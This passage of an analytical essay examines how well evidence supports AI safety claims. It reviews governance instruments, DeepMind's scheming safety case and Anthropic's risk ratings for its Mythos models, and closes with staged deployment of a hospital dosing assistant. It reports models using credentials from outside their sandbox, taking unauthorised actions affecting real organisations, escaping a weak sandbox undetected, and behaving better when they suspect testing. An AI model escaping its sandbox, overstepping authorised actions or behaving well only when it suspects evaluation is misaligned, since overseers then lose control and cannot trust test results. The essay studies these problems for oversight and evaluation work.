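The decision rule requires an error rate, which testers can estimate for a product that answers questions about doses. Developers of general-purpose models also make other kinds of claims, such as that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu sort claims by whether behavioural tests can support them. Tests can show that a model has a capability, or that its bias and sensitivity to changed inputs stay within stated limits. They cannot rule out a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive, because a model could conceal either during tests.

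Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if outsiders can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. To find out how often governments depend on such claims, they reviewed 21 governance instruments, such as laws, standards and voluntary codes. Four of these, including a vetoed California bill, served as comparisons. For each instrument, they compared the model access its evidence requires with the access outside testers ordinarily get.

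They found no instrument whose claims could all be checked with present access. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it mostly concerns properties that tests can measure, such as bias. Three got the lowest rating: the vetoed bill, the law that California passed instead (SB-53), and the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover human oversight and conformity assessment. For example, the AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be.

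The review is weaker evidence about the law than its ratings suggest. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts, and the claim that the rules demand proof of absence is largely their own inference. By their account, developers must report under SB-53 how they assess catastrophic risks and disclose critical incidents within 15 days. They reason that such a report means little unless the developer can show that its model has no hidden objectives. But a developer could comply by stating honestly what its tests can't rule out. They concede that many of these rules may be meant to regulate how companies work rather than to require proof about a model. They work for Lexsi Labs, an AI company that may have an interest in what regulators accept as evidence.

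The distinction between the two kinds of claim doesn't depend on the legal survey, and Seth and Sankarapu defend it against several objections. One is that aviation and medicine manage with tests and safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). They reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how AI systems fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what those products can do.

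They think a more serious objection is that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile, since a probe can give the same reading every time without detecting what matters. They therefore want probes, patching and before-and-after comparisons to agree. Agreement would help, but all three could miss the same problem if researchers use them to look for the same wrong thing, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

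Their proposed trial has some useful safeguards. An outside verifier would set the pass marks in advance, repeat the developer's measurements in a secure computing environment, and publish the result even if the model failed. They think such a trial is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but not yet fully feasible for the largest models, which raise most of the concern about hidden objectives.

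Another objection is that developers can limit the harm a model could do, whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such limits work only while the protective measures hold, and that laws often require information about the model itself. But the limits may still be the better option for someone deciding whether to deploy a system. If a pharmacist has to approve every dose, the hospital has much less need to know whether the text predictor has a hidden objective.

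### An outside review of a safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled people and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

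Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness in the case were similar, checking whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task. A model might fail such a test simply because it is bad at using software tools. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers found only two very informative. They concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use.

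The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This was an accident, but a saboteur who could send out the same update would not have needed much stealth before the damage was done. The reviewers' other main example fits less well. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, less than their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

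Barrett and colleagues argue that evidence about a product is not enough without evidence about the process and the organisation behind it. They give four reasons:

- Results for one version don't carry over to the next unless the developer controls and retests every change.
- The testing equipment may be faulty, or the model may interfere with it.
- Test scores don't show whether anyone in the company has the authority to stop a release when there is commercial pressure to go ahead.
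- A safety case is only as good as the people who write and maintain it.

A model's score could not have revealed the problems Anthropic had with its testing in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a configuration error connected models to the open internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations, and that the company's first search of its records missed one of the four resulting incidents.

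The review has limits too. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of what they found missing may exist unpublished. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, in order to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases.

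Time may be the hardest problem for reviews like this one. Six people spent about a day a week on this one for three months, and that covered only one round of comments. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1, so a three-month review that began when 5.1 was released would have ended after 5.2 came out.

### The "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Anthropic also said the model more often voiced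 suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 on some tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be more careful because of its training, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about which of these explanations accounted for better behaviour in other newer models.

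Anthropic's risk rating of "low" is less reassuring than its earlier ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial of this kind of assessment, concluded that the risk was very low, and Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos 5 the same rating in June. Mythos 5 then took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August the company raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

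The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and that it changed the rating because of uncertainty. But the incidents seem to be a reason to trust those arguments less, since the company had rated Mythos 5 "very low" only weeks before the UK AISI test. A forum post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the test's transcripts when it published its August assessment.

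A low risk rating can be consistent with doubts about the tests if it rests mainly on other evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims that depend on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly | Behaviour-based |
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely | The record of other systems |
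| The training methods are unlikely to have produced it | Mechanism-based |
| The alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Mostly behaviour-based, with some evidence from inside the model |
| Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Mechanism-based |

Several moderately good reasons can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. If Claude models behave better when they suspect a test, the evidence from earlier models and the alignment assessment would both be weaker. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. According to cheema, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The rating for Mythos 5.2 therefore has to depend more on training and safeguards than the August rating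 did. The claim about covert abilities also looks weaker after UK AISI's test, in which a pre-release version often escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm.

METR (2026) also evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September, under an unpaid agreement. The agreement covered the model's ability to do AI research, not its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. That finding helps a regulator judge how much harm the model could do, but not how likely it is to try to do harm.

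Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating, but says that such judgments ultimately come down to "vibes". The decision rule suggests that they would improve if Anthropic stated roughly how probable it thinks a catastrophe is, what would count as one, and what evidence would change its estimate. A regulator would need this information to compare the risk with the benefits. Anthropic may well be right that the risk is low. But restricted access and monitoring, if independent auditors can inspect them, give outsiders better grounds for confidence than good behaviour in tests that the model may have recognised.

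### What regulators can ask for

Most outside testing of leading models still depends on voluntary agreements. Seth and Sankarapu describe the evidence UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research gather this way as overwhelmingly behavioural, although UK AISI gets deeper access to some models. A company that offers access voluntarily can also choose what testers examine, and METR's work on Mythos 5.2 did not include alignment.

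A regulator may be able to ask for evidence that voluntary testers seldom get. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. But even an inspector with full access may be unable to confirm that a model has no hidden objectives, because the legal power does not provide a validated tool for finding them.

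A regulator could still require developers to say which kind of evidence supports each claim. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting a model's capability, its robustness and the developer's governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score. In a combined score, an excellent test result could hide that nobody has the authority to withdraw the product.

### Releasing a system in stages

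A hospital could introduce the text predictor in stages, starting with one in which pharmacists check every answer before anyone acts on it. A wrong answer would then do little more than take up a pharmacist's time, so the decision rule would allow this first stage on fairly weak evidence.

At 200 answers a day, the hospital would have 6,000 checked answers after 30 days. If all of them were right, the product would meet the standard for a *C* of 2,000, and the hospital could consider letting nurses use it with fewer checks. If one were wrong, the hospital would need about 9,500 checked answers in total, with no other error. These would be real questions from the ward, so any difference in how the model behaves under test would affect the results less. The results would support only similar use. For example, a month on an adult ward would be poor evidence about children's doses.

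The pharmacists could also become careless. Barrett and colleagues warn that people who oversee AI systems tend to trust them too readily and to tire of alerts. Someone who has approved 4,000 correct doses may not read the next one closely. The hospital could measure this by adding a few wrong answers and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

Anthropic uses a different kind of staged release, offering two versions of one model to limit who can use its riskier abilities. A good record for Fable 5.2 among the public is weak evidence about Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards and different users. Restricting customers' access also does little about risks inside the company. The August *Risk Report* treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own. It also covers a more powerful model that, according to Axios, the company did not plan to release.

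### When the system changes

An update can make much of this evidence out of date. Ulurmak and Kurban call for version-locked evaluation, in which each result applies to one fixed version of a model. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 came from an early version, more than six weeks before the release. A hospital could ask its supplier to keep the version fixed, announce any change in advance, and make the old version available in case the new one does worse.

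Evidence about how a developer works can remain valid after a model update more readily than a test score can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relied on the August report to support its own low rating, although Opus 5.5 is a different model. Relying on the report's claims about monitoring or training methods is reasonable if Anthropic used the same methods for both models, but relying on its claims about how the earlier model behaved in tests is not. If a developer changes its training methods, it also needs a new argument for the claims about training.

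Rebuilding a record need not take as long as building the first one. Suppose pharmacists have confirmed the old version's answers to 6,000 dosing questions, and the hospital gives the same questions to the new version. If the doses differ for only 60 questions, the pharmacists can check those in an hour or so. They must also look for guidance that has changed since the first test, because both versions may give the same outdated dose. If the developer has used the 6,000 questions to train the new version, the hospital will need new ones.
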